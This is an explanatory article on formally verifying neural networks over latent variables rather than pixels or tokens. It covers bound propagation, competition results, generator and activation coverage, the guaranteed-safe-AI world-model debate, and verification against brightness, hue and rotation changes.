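# Verifying neural networks over meaningful latent variables instead of pixels or tokens

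## Checking a neural network by proof, and the limits of pixel and token neighbourhoods

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves. A proof covers every input in a set, usually an infinite one, whereas testing covers only the finite list of inputs that were tried. Much of the field's work responds to adversarial examples, such as photographs whose pixels someone has changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify them. Most proofs to date therefore concern small numerical changes around a single image.

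People who depend on a network often care about larger changes, such as fog, a turned head or the same request in different words. Some researchers try to state what the network must do in terms of *latent variables* rather than pixels or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). A latent variable is a quantity from which one can generate inputs, or into which a network encodes them. These methods build on ordinary verification tools and inherit their limits.

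### Properties and verdicts

A *property*, or specification, is a statement of the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this condition". If f is the network, X the set of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs, the property is f(x) ∈ Y for all x ∈ X. The inputs need not be images. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a network from Collins Aerospace that predicts how long an aircraft component will last. Some of its properties require the prediction to stay stable when a few sensor readings shift, and others require it to fall in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges.

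A *verifier* is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to settle whether the property holds. It proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in the set whose output breaks the condition), or reports "unknown" because it could not decide, often because time ran out. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to catch. The competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict, deducts 150 for a wrong one and gives none for "unknown".

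All three verdicts concern a mathematical description of the network, which may differ from the program that runs. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources of such differences. Developers usually export a network to another file format before they verify it, and the export can change its behaviour. Most verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, whereas hardware rounds. Because of rounding, the organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 got different outputs when they replayed the same counterexamples on different machines, and an input could break the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. *TORCHLEAN* defines the network once, inside the proof assistant Lean, and uses that definition both to run the network and to check bounds on it. Lean's proofs do not cover the fast code that runs on graphics processors.

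### Carrying bounds through a network

The strongest current verifiers rely on *bound propagation*. They start with the range of each input, work out the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer, and check the output range against the property.

A very small network is enough to show the method. It has one input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

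h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y ≤ 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. It is true, because the network computes the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 on this range. In interval arithmetic, if x lies in [−1, 1], then h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1], so their sum y lies in [0, 2]. Since 2 is greater than 1.5, the verifier can neither prove nor disprove the property. The bound is correct but loose, because y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on the same x.

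A second layer makes matters worse. Let

a = max(0, h₁ + h₂)

b = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

z = a − b

For positive x the two terms cancel and z is 0, and for negative x, z equals −x, so the true range of z is [0, 1]. Intervals put a in [0, 2] and b in [0, 1], which gives z the range [−1, 2]. The computed range was twice as wide as the true one after one layer, and it is three times as wide after two. Each layer starts from the inflated ranges of the previous one and loses further dependencies. In a deep network this can produce a *vacuous bound*, one that is valid but too weak to exclude anything of interest.

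Splitting the input region at x = 0 repairs this. On the left half, h₁ is always 0 and h₂ lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. The right half is the mirror image, so y ≤ 1.5 holds on both halves, which proves the property. The deeper output z needs more splits. Its range on the left half is now exact, but on the right half intervals still give [−1, 1], although z is always 0 there. Splitting the right half in two gives [−0.5, 0.5] on each piece. Halving every piece again halves the error and doubles the number of pieces.

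Splitting the input range is practical when a network has one input. But a small colour image has 3,072 input numbers, and cutting each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Verifiers for images therefore often split on neurons, treating the case where a neuron's incoming sum is negative separately from the case where it is positive. In each case the ReLU is a straight line, so it adds no looseness to the bounds. *Branch and bound* is the loop of computing bounds, discarding the pieces where the bounds prove the property, and splitting the rest.

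Tighter bounds also reduce the need to split. Tools such as α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, bound each neuron from above and below by linear functions of the input instead of constants. In the example, h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2 for every x in [−1, 1]. Adding these inequalities cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum, without any splitting. The terms rarely cancel this neatly in real networks. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, notes that such methods can fail in silly ways because their over-approximations are severe, but still work well in practice.

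### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete, as the first attempt on y showed. Branch and bound can make it complete for ReLU networks, because a network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons and is linear within each one. For networks with smooth functions such as the sigmoid, completeness can be impossible in principle. In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) used a solver that handles such functions, and they point out that no amount of refinement guarantees that it will give an answer.

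One entry in the 2026 competition indicates how much splitting helps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal incomplete verifier. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample by adjusting the input step by step in the direction that most worsens the output. If that fails, it computes linear bounds without splitting and stops, whether or not they prove the property. It decided 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while α,β-CROWN, which uses splitting, decided 3,164. The gap varied widely with the type of problem. SuperSimple decided 149 of 150 problems on a malware detector, but only 92 of 186 on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where α,β-CROWN decided all of them.

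A verifier that is complete "given enough time" may still not finish within a practical time limit. Konstantin Kaulen, who wrote SuperSimple, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers that he had trained to be provable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per run, 2,994 runs timed out. Even among networks trained this way, a more accurate classifier can be harder to verify. Widening one of them raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of test images with a correct and proved label fell from 66.0% to 60.3%, and timeouts more than doubled.

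When exact analysis is too slow, some tools give a weaker guarantee. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present a verifier that handles video classifiers, networks that run on graphs, and changes to a network's own weights. They write that the computation needed for exact analysis grows exponentially with the number of neurons that can switch on or off within the input set. For large networks, the verifier has a second mode that samples inputs and returns a statistical guarantee. A *certificate*, meaning a proved bound, can thus be one of two kinds, which are easy to confuse in a summary table. A deterministic certificate holds for every member of the input set, while a statistical one holds with a stated confidence for inputs drawn from some distribution.

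### What a norm ball leaves out

For images, the usual set X is a *norm ball*: all inputs whose numerical distance from a given input is at most a fixed radius ε. The most common distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ball is then a box,

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }.

The property requires that every image in the box receive the same label as the image at its centre. Researchers call this local robustness.

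A typical radius is 1/255, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. Image files store brightness in 256 steps, so each value may move up one step, move down one step or stay the same. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this allows about 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A proof can cover all of them, which no amount of testing could do, but to a person they all look like the same photograph.

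Fog, by contrast, changes nearly every pixel value by much more than one step, and a turned head moves edges across the image. Enlarging the ball to include such changes does not work, because at radius 0.5 the ball around any image contains the uniformly grey image, whose values are all 0.5. The balls around two photographs with different labels then share that image, and no classifier can give it both labels. Even at much smaller radii, the ball contains many images that no longer show what the original showed. A one-pixel shift of a sharp black-and-white edge changes some values by the full 1.0, so any ball that contains this harmless shift contains every possible image.

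Serrano and colleagues conclude that robustness of this kind limits how far small perturbations can change the output, but does not show which images in general the network will handle correctly. They trace the difficulty to the specification. Nobody knows how to write down, as a condition on pixel values, the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

One benchmark in the competition, MetaRoom, starts from a physical change, the movement of a camera through a room. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forward or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. MetaRoom converts each movement into a minimum and maximum value for every pixel and gives the verifier the resulting box. The box contains every view along the movement, but it also contains many images that no camera position would produce, because each pixel can vary independently.

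Text has the opposite problem, since tokens are discrete. No word lies 1/255 away from another, so a verifier cannot shrink the change until the proof becomes easy. Running the network on every variant can take too long, even if the only changes are synonym swaps. A 20-word message with four acceptable synonyms for each word has 5²⁰ versions, about 95 trillion, and checking a thousand per second would take about three thousand years. Those versions would still omit every paraphrase that reorders the sentence or changes its length. Allowing any string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would raise the count to about 10⁹⁴.

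### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020 and is the best public record of what verifiers can do. Its tasks include aircraft control, power grids, malware detection and object recognition. The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 verdicts on six of the benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Benchmark and task | Parameters | What may vary | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
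|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4 thousand | 30 numbers that encode a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13 thousand | 5 flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT, image classification by a transformer | 68–76 thousand | 3,072 pixel values | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 pixel values | 127 | 33 | 40 |
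| cGAN, image generation and distance estimation | 0.5–68 million | 5 inputs to a generator | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16, image classification | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to difficulty. Every property of the largest network, VGG16, gets a verdict, partly because some of them let only one pixel change. The winning tool leaves more than a third of the properties of the smallest transformers undecided. The *transformer* is the architecture behind modern language models, and bound propagation is harder on it because it multiplies computed quantities together, whereas older networks only add them up and apply a ReLU. The ViT benchmark excludes properties that a basic method could prove, so the undecided share overstates how hard a typical case would be. But the benchmark also uses networks shrunk to two or three layers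 to make verification feasible.

Progress on these transformers has been slow. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and 123 in 2026. Another 2026 entrant, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but that result needs confirmation. The benchmark has hardly any properties with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Building a verifier has become much easier. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it came second overall in 2026, proving 111 of the transformer properties.

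A frontier language model is far beyond this range. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their latest models, but OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many as VGG16 and over two million times as many as the transformers in the competition. A language model also runs again for every token and reads its own earlier output each time, whereas a classifier runs once and returns a label. A proof about a whole answer would have to cover hundreds of linked runs.

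### Variables that carry meaning

Varying only a few inputs may avoid part of this difficulty. The cGAN networks in the table have up to 68 million parameters, but only five numbers vary, and α,β-CROWN decided 20 of the 21 properties. Serrano and colleagues also point out that moving the problem from pixels to a few latent variables lets verifiers scale better. Ranges of such variables can also be readable, since an engineer can judge a condition like "every yaw angle between these two values" but can hardly judge a box of pixel values.

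Three kinds of latent variable matter in this work. *Codes* are the numbers given to a *generator*, a network that turns them into an input such as an image. *Activations* are the vectors that a layer of the network produces for an input. *Features of a replacement network* are the quantities that a more readable network, such as a sparse autoencoder, computes when it replaces part of the original.

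Some papers on verification use "latent space" in a different sense. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2026) works with zonotopes, which are sets of points of the form c + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ, where c and the g's are fixed vectors and each coefficient α ranges over [−1, 1]. Such a set is a projection, or shadow, of the m-dimensional cube of coefficients. The cube stays the same as the set passes through the network, so the algorithm can translate a condition on the output into a condition on the coefficients, and then into a condition on the input. It can then discard parts of the input set that cannot contain a counterexample. The paper calls the cube a latent space, but for a norm ball its coordinates are the individual pixel changes, plus an extra coordinate for each ReLU that the algorithm had to approximate, and none of them represents a meaningful property such as fog or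 pose.

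## When a proof about latent variables covers real inputs

A verifier can prove that a classifier gives the right label to every image that a generator draws from a range of latent codes. The engineers who rely on the classifier want to know about photographs from a real camera, and no photograph appears anywhere in the proof. Let g be the generator, Z the range of codes, f the classifier, Y the acceptable outputs and R the real inputs that matter. The proof and the wish are then different statements:

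proved: f(g(z)) ∈ Y for every z ∈ Z

wanted: f(x) is acceptable for every x ∈ R

Four premises connect them:

1. The proof is correct.
2. Every input in R belongs to the verified set, or lies close enough to it.
3. Each latent value means what its label says.
4. The output condition Y captures what people care about.

Only the correctness of the proof is purely mathematical. The other premises are at least partly claims about the world, so they need evidence.

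### The proof, the labels and the output condition

A proof that ignores the rounding computers do can still be relevant if the property holds by a large enough margin. If a proof shows that the correct label leads by 0.3, and rounding can shift that lead by at most 0.001, the label still leads, although someone must establish the 0.001 bound. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* by arguing that a proof that ignores rounding is irrelevant. Rounding inside the generator matters less, because real photographs do not come from the generator.

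Labels matter most when the correct answer depends on the latent value. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a lane marker, and a verifier proves that the estimate is always within 0.25 metres of the distance given to the generator. If the generator is given 2.0 metres but draws the marker where a real camera would show it at 2.2 metres, the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.45 metres on the road. Serrano and colleagues, who proved a property of this kind, therefore call it correctness "modulo the learned decoder". In classification, if the range of codes is wide enough for the generator to turn a handwritten 7 into a 1, the property holds only if the classifier labels that 1 as a 7.

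Latent variables describe inputs, so they do little to help specify the output condition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts outside the conversation, so a formal condition needs a measurable stand-in for harm. The stand-in may track harm well in ordinary use but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the stand-in. It can help to state the condition for a whole system instead of one component. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels.

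### Coverage by generators, activations and replacement networks

A generator may be unable to produce some real images. One trained on daytime photographs of fog may have no code for fog lit by headlights, so a proof over all its codes doesn't cover such scenes. A generator can also produce images that no camera would record. Including them doesn't invalidate a successful proof, but the proof can fail because the classifier misclassifies one of them.

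Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, joined classifiers to learned generators and verified the combination. They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. They also note that when verification fails, one can inspect the counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator caused the failure. A successful proof provides no counterexample to inspect, so a flaw in the generator can go unnoticed.

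Strictly speaking, hardly any real photograph is in the verified set. The images from a generator with five inputs lie on a surface of at most five dimensions in a pixel space with thousands of dimensions, and camera sensor noise is enough to move a photograph off that surface. In practice, coverage can only mean that each real image is close to some generated image.

Proofs about activations need no generator. We can split the network f into an encoder e (the layers up to some point) and the remaining layers d, so that f(x) = d(e(x)). If a verifier proves that d behaves acceptably on a set A of activations, the network behaves acceptably on every input whose activation falls in A. The proof covers all real inputs only if A contains e(x) for every real input x.

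The small network from the interval bounds example, with h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x) and y = h₁ + h₂, also shows how the choice of A can go wrong. Interval arithmetic could not prove y ≤ 1.5 for x between −1 and 1, because it let h₁ and h₂ vary independently over [0, 1]. If A is the box [0, 1] × [0, 1], it contains every reachable activation (one that some input in this range produces), but also the unreachable point (1, 1), where y is 2. Including unreachable activations in A makes a proof harder but cannot make it unsound.

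Omitting reachable activations is more dangerous. Suppose someone builds the box from activations observed only on inputs between −0.3 and 0.3. Each hidden value then ranges over [0, 0.3], and the verifier proves that y ≤ 0.6. But at x = 1 the output is 1, so the bound is false for the network even though the proof is correct for the box. In large models it is strongly tempting to build A from recorded activations, because bounds carried forward from the input become too loose to be useful after enough layers. Unreachable activations are also an issue in latent adversarial training, where an optimiser perturbs activations directly.

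A proof about a replacement network concerns a different function from the original model. Suppose the proof shows that the replacement's score for the right answer leads by at least 0.3 on every input in a set X. If the original's lead never differs from the replacement's by more than 0.1 on X, the original leads by at least 0.2. If the leads can differ by 0.4, the proof does not rule out a wrong answer from the original. The bound on this difference must hold for every input in X, but researchers usually measure an average error over a sample.

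### How near a real image must be to a generated one

For a generator, a short calculation turns "close enough" into a number. Define the margin m(x) as the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The classifier is right whenever the margin is positive. Now assume three things:

m(x′) ≥ γ for every generated image x′

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for any two images x and x′ with the same correct label

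every real image lies within distance ρ of a generated image with the same correct label

The number L, called a Lipschitz constant, limits how fast the margin can change. Going from the generated image to the real one changes the margin by at most Lρ, so for every real image

m(x) ≥ γ − Lρ.

If a classifier's margin is at least γ = 0.3 on all generated images and changes by at most L = 2 per unit of distance, and every real image lies within 0.1 of a generated one, then the margin on real images is at least 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1. The classifier therefore labels every real image correctly. If the distance is 0.2, the bound falls to 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1. The classifier may still be right on every real image, but the bound no longer guarantees it. The guarantee holds only for distances below γ/L = 0.15.

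The verifier supplies γ. A valid L can be computed from the network's weights by multiplying the most that each layer can stretch a distance, but the product grows quickly. For ten layers that each at most double distances, L is 1,024, and ρ would have to be below 0.0003. The true rate of change is usually much smaller, but proving a smaller bound is itself a verification problem. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it multiplies γ and L by the same factor.

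ρ depends on what real images look like, so it can't be calculated from the network alone. A distance of 0.1 would also require the generator to reproduce the photograph almost exactly. If distance is Euclidean and the image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, that distance allows a typical error of 0.1/√3072 ≈ 0.0018 per value, which is less than half of one brightness step in an image file.

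A verifier can do without L by checking a thickened set, which contains every image within ρ of a generated one. A proof over that set applies directly to any real image in it, as long as the real and generated images have the same label. However, the verifier must then handle all the pixel dimensions again, and avoiding them was a large part of the appeal of latent variables.

Coverage is easier to establish for one photograph than for all of them. An optimiser can search for the code whose image is closest to the photograph. If it finds an image within ρ, the photograph is close enough, but its label still needs separate support. If the search fails, the optimiser may have missed a better code, but treating the photograph as uncovered is the cautious choice.

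### From activations back to pixels

For a proof about activations, one can ask how large a change to the input it tolerates. Suppose the decision stays the same for every activation within distance r of e(x), and the encoder magnifies input changes at most M-fold. An input change of size s then moves the activation by at most Ms. The decision therefore cannot change as long as

s ≤ r/M.

If the decision tolerates an activation change of 5 and the encoder magnifies changes at most 50-fold, the input radius is 5/50 = 0.1.

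*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) states the same relation for concept bottleneck models. These networks score attributes that people can name, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and then choose a label from those scores alone. To move the scores by a given amount, an attacker must change the input by at least that amount divided by the Lipschitz constant of the layers that compute the scores.

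A large tolerance in activation space therefore means little without M. If we multiply the encoder's output by 1,000 and divide the weights applied to it by 1,000, the network computes the same function. The tolerated activation change grows from 5 to 5,000, but M grows from 50 to 50,000, so the input radius is still 0.1.

This inequality also yields only an ordinary norm ball of inputs. A foggy version of a photograph might lie at distance 10 from the original, where the bound allows the activation to move by as much as 500. The activation may actually move by less than 5, and running the encoder is enough to check this for one foggy image. But a claim about all foggy images requires a reason to believe that A contains all their activations.

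### When a learned perturbation set approximates a real change

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, gave conditions under which a generator trained on examples comes close to a real change. They started from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x, such as the same room under different lighting. Their generator takes the original image and a latent code and returns a changed image. The perturbation set of x is then

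S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

They asked for two properties. The *necessary subset* property holds for a pair if S(x) contains an image within a stated error δ of x̃. The *sufficient likelihood* property holds if codes drawn at random from the permitted region give x̃ an average probability density of at least a stated value. Sufficient likelihood matters for generating realistic extra training images. A worst-case proof depends on the necessary subset property, which is coverage for a single pair.

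Wong and Kolter proved that a conditional variational autoencoder has both properties if it is trained well enough. Its encoder takes both images and outputs a bell-shaped distribution of codes, while a second network, the prior, outputs another from the original image alone. Training reduces the generator's error in rebuilding x̃ from the encoder's codes and brings the two distributions closer together.

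The argument for coverage goes as follows. Let D be the bound that training achieves on the expected squared error over the encoder's codes. Take a region around the centre of the encoder's distribution that holds a fraction 1 − α of the probability. Some code in that region must have a squared error of at most D/(1 − α), since otherwise the region alone would push the average above D. If D is 2 and the region holds 80% of the probability, it contains a code with squared error of at most 2.5. Because the prior is close to the encoder's distribution, this code also lies within a known distance of the prior's centre, measured in the prior's own units of spread:

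ε = Br + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ).

Here r is the radius of the region, each Kᵢ limits how much the two distributions differ in one latent dimension, and B depends on the Kᵢ. As training approaches its theoretical ideal, ε shrinks to r and the error to zero. Wong and Kolter note that real models may never reach that ideal.

The theorem is guaranteed to hold for any pair on which the model meets the training thresholds, but the model is not guaranteed to meet them on a new pair. Wong and Kolter therefore measured errors on held-out images. They reported a mean error of 0.005 for a set of twelve image corruptions, including blur and weather effects, and 0.006 for changes of lighting. Their method for choosing ε is also empirical. It takes the largest distance that any pair in a validation set requires, and a new pair may require more. When they tested classifiers on the corruptions, they used radii of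 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the encoded pairs, so even the largest set left out a quarter of the encodings.

A function can have a low average and still have a high maximum. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that is zero except for a triangular spike of height a and width 2/a². With a = 100, the spike reaches 100, yet the average over a standard normal distribution is only about 0.004, and a thousand random draws would all miss the spike more than 90% of the time. They use the example to show that a well-trained generator can still produce images far from the real one. The same arithmetic applies to rare real images that lie far from every generated one.

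The measured average errors are also large when put into the margin inequality. With values between 0 and 1, a mean squared error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.07 per value, or 18 of the 255 brightness steps. For an image of 3,072 values, the Euclidean distance is √(0.005 × 3,072) ≈ 3.9. If the margin can change by 2 per unit of distance, it can be 7.8 lower on the real image than on the generated one. A margin of 0.3 on the generated images is therefore far too small for a proof to carry over, even when the real and generated images look alike.

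A sample can support a weaker claim. If 1,000 real images, drawn independently from one source, all lie within ρ of a generated image with the same correct label, then with 95% confidence at least 99.7% of the images from that source do. But the same sample could test the classifier directly, without a verifier. If the classifier labelled all 1,000 correctly, its error rate would be at most 0.3% with the same confidence. The proof has an advantage when conditions change within the verified set, or when an adversary picks the input. If heavy fog becomes more common, the tested error rate no longer applies, but the proof still holds for each heavy-fog image within ρ of a generated one.

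### The dispute over world models

Dalrymple and colleagues want to state properties over much more than a set of images. In their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, a *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model, or bounds the probability that it does not. An image generator is like a small world model that covers only what a camera would record in a given situation. The full proposal also requires a model that predicts what happens after the system acts.

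They rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, and a learned image generator belongs roughly there. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a "sound abstraction" of physical law, meaning roughly that it allows for everything the real system can do. This is the same coverage premise, applied to the behaviour of the physical world instead of a set of photographs.

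Critics doubt that anyone can establish such coverage. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but no proof covered the physical process of landing. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. It is also hard to confirm that the machine in front of a user is the one the proof describes. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that a world model moves the problem, since someone must then show that the model matches reality, and that this effort should go into asking directly what could go wrong.

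Dickson's main example is DNA synthesis. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a bound. Dickson replies that this would require simulating whole human bodies for years, when a leading simulation in 2022 covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. The objection is convincing against a guarantee about harm in general, but much weaker against another item on the proposal's list, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification names the forbidden sequences, verifying the synthesiser does not require a model of the human body, although the hardware still has to work as described.

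*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by one of the proposal's co-authors, mainly argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature or using complete data about the starting conditions. Like the box that contained unreachable activations, a model that allows outcomes that can't occur may prevent a proof but cannot lead to a false one.

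The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether a model can allow for everything that might happen and still rule out enough to be useful. Anyone can make a model sound by letting it permit more outcomes. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and checking the specification against all of them. If that set includes every sudden step into the road, a car may have no provably safe option except to stay parked. The essay's example of a useful abstraction is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, but the essay acknowledges that the abstraction has no certified error bound. The example shows that rough models can be useful, which few critics would deny, but not that anyone can prove them sound.

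Dalrymple and colleagues also propose including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps, then the system is safe in reality for those steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this gives about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. ε has to be estimated from evidence about the world, and the estimate may be too low for a system that searches for high-scoring plans, because some plans may score well precisely where the model is wrong.

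Short horizons limit the damage, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, monitoring it while it runs, and verifying it again before the next period. If observations depart from the model's predictions, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. For an image classifier, the monitor could be the search for a nearby generated image described above. Monitoring helps because it replaces a claim about all future inputs with a check on each input as it arrives. It works only if the monitor detects the departure in time and the backup is itself safe, since, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, one cannot simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

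Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model those assumptions are at least written down. Testing, for instance, assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. A regulator or a rival can more easily challenge written assumptions, but the assumptions may still be false.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the original aim in 2024 was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it would broaden its mathematical tools instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use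 them, because frontier AI had progressed faster than expected. It also cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI. The programme now concentrates on an assurance toolkit and its use in cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. It is easier to prove things about software than about a road or a human body, because the program text that a verifier analyses is also what the computer runs, apart from compilers and hardware. Dickson, too, expects code verification to remain worthwhile for powerful AI systems.

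## Changes of an image that a formula describes

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels by subtracting one pixel from another, so its margin is x₁ − x₂. In one photograph, x₁ is 0.60 and x₂ is 0.45, so the margin is 0.15. If a change in light adds the same amount b to every pixel, the margin becomes (x₁ + b) − (x₂ + b), which is still 0.15. A verifier that keeps track of b can therefore prove that the label stays the same for every brightness shift of up to 0.1. The norm ball of radius 0.1 contains all of those shifted images, but it also contains an image in which x₁ falls to 0.50 and x₂ rises to 0.55. The margin there is −0.05, so the property is false over the ball.

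The latent variable in this example is b, and a formula gives the image for each of its values. Rotation angle, hue and the strength of a blur work the same way. If g(x, κ) is the version of image x that the formula gives for parameter κ, the property is

f(g(x, κ)) ∈ Y for every κ in a stated range.

The formula defines the perturbation set, so nobody has to show that a generator learned it properly. The hard part is preserving how the pixels vary together, since they all depend on the same κ, while propagating bounds through the network.

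### Turning the formula into layers

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) introduced Semantify-NN, which builds the formula into the network as extra layers in front of the classifier. The combined network takes the formula's parameters as input, and the photograph becomes a set of constants inside the new layers. An ordinary verifier then handles one or two inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

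For brightness and contrast, the new layers compute

x′ = min(max((1 + c)x + b, 0), 1),

where b shifts the brightness, c stretches the contrast, and the clipping keeps each pixel between black and white. If u stands for (1 + c)x + b, the clipped value equals ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1), so standard neurons can compute it exactly. Hue also fits. As the hue moves around the colour wheel, the red, green and blue values rise, stay level and fall in straight segments, and a sum of ReLUs reproduces such a curve without error.

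Some changes can be verified without bounds. An image has finitely many shifts by whole pixels and finitely many positions for a black square, so Mohapatra and colleagues ran the classifier on all of them. This does not work for an angle, because even a million test angles between 0 and 90 degrees leave untested angles between them.

The table gives their average results for a fully connected classifier of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The numbers before the last column are the largest changes for which the verifier proved that the classifier does not switch to a randomly chosen wrong label. The last column gives the smallest change at which a grid search found that it does switch.

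| Change | Box around the pixels | Extra layers | Extra layers and splitting | Smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (degrees on the colour wheel) | 1.7 | 21 | 58 | 87 |
| Saturation (scale 0 to 1) | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness (scale 0 to 1) | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

Every column uses the same classifier and underlying verifier. For lightness, the provable range grows more than 200-fold because the verifier no longer has to cover images that a change of lightness could not produce.

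### Why the range must be split

The extra layers alone leave a large gap between the verified result and the attack's result, and splitting closes most of it. One reason for the gap is that linear bounds get looser as the range grows. Mohapatra and colleagues also proved a more basic limit, which is that any proof made in a single pass with linear bounds covers every weighted average of the images in the set as well as the images themselves.

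The average of two brightness shifts is another brightness shift, at least until clipping sets in, so covering the averages makes the proof no harder. For rotation, however, the average of an upright stroke and the same stroke turned by 90 degrees is a faint plus sign, and a single pass over that range could succeed only if the classifier gave the plus sign the same label as the stroke. The verifier therefore has to split the range into pieces short enough that the averages keep the stroke's label.

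For rotation, Mohapatra and colleagues needed about 40,000 pieces. They reduced the computation by using one set of linear bounds for each hundred neighbouring pieces. On a network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits, the average provable rotation rose from 0.6 to 46 degrees, close to the 51 degrees at which an attack succeeded. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, it reached only 11 degrees, while the attack succeeded at 31.

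A proof for the whole range requires a proof for every piece. In one experiment, *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) split rotations of up to 40 degrees in either direction into 200 pieces. The verifier proved 82.1% of the pieces, but only 15% of the images had a proof for the full range. If the failures had been spread randomly, almost no image would have had all 200 pieces proved, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain images.

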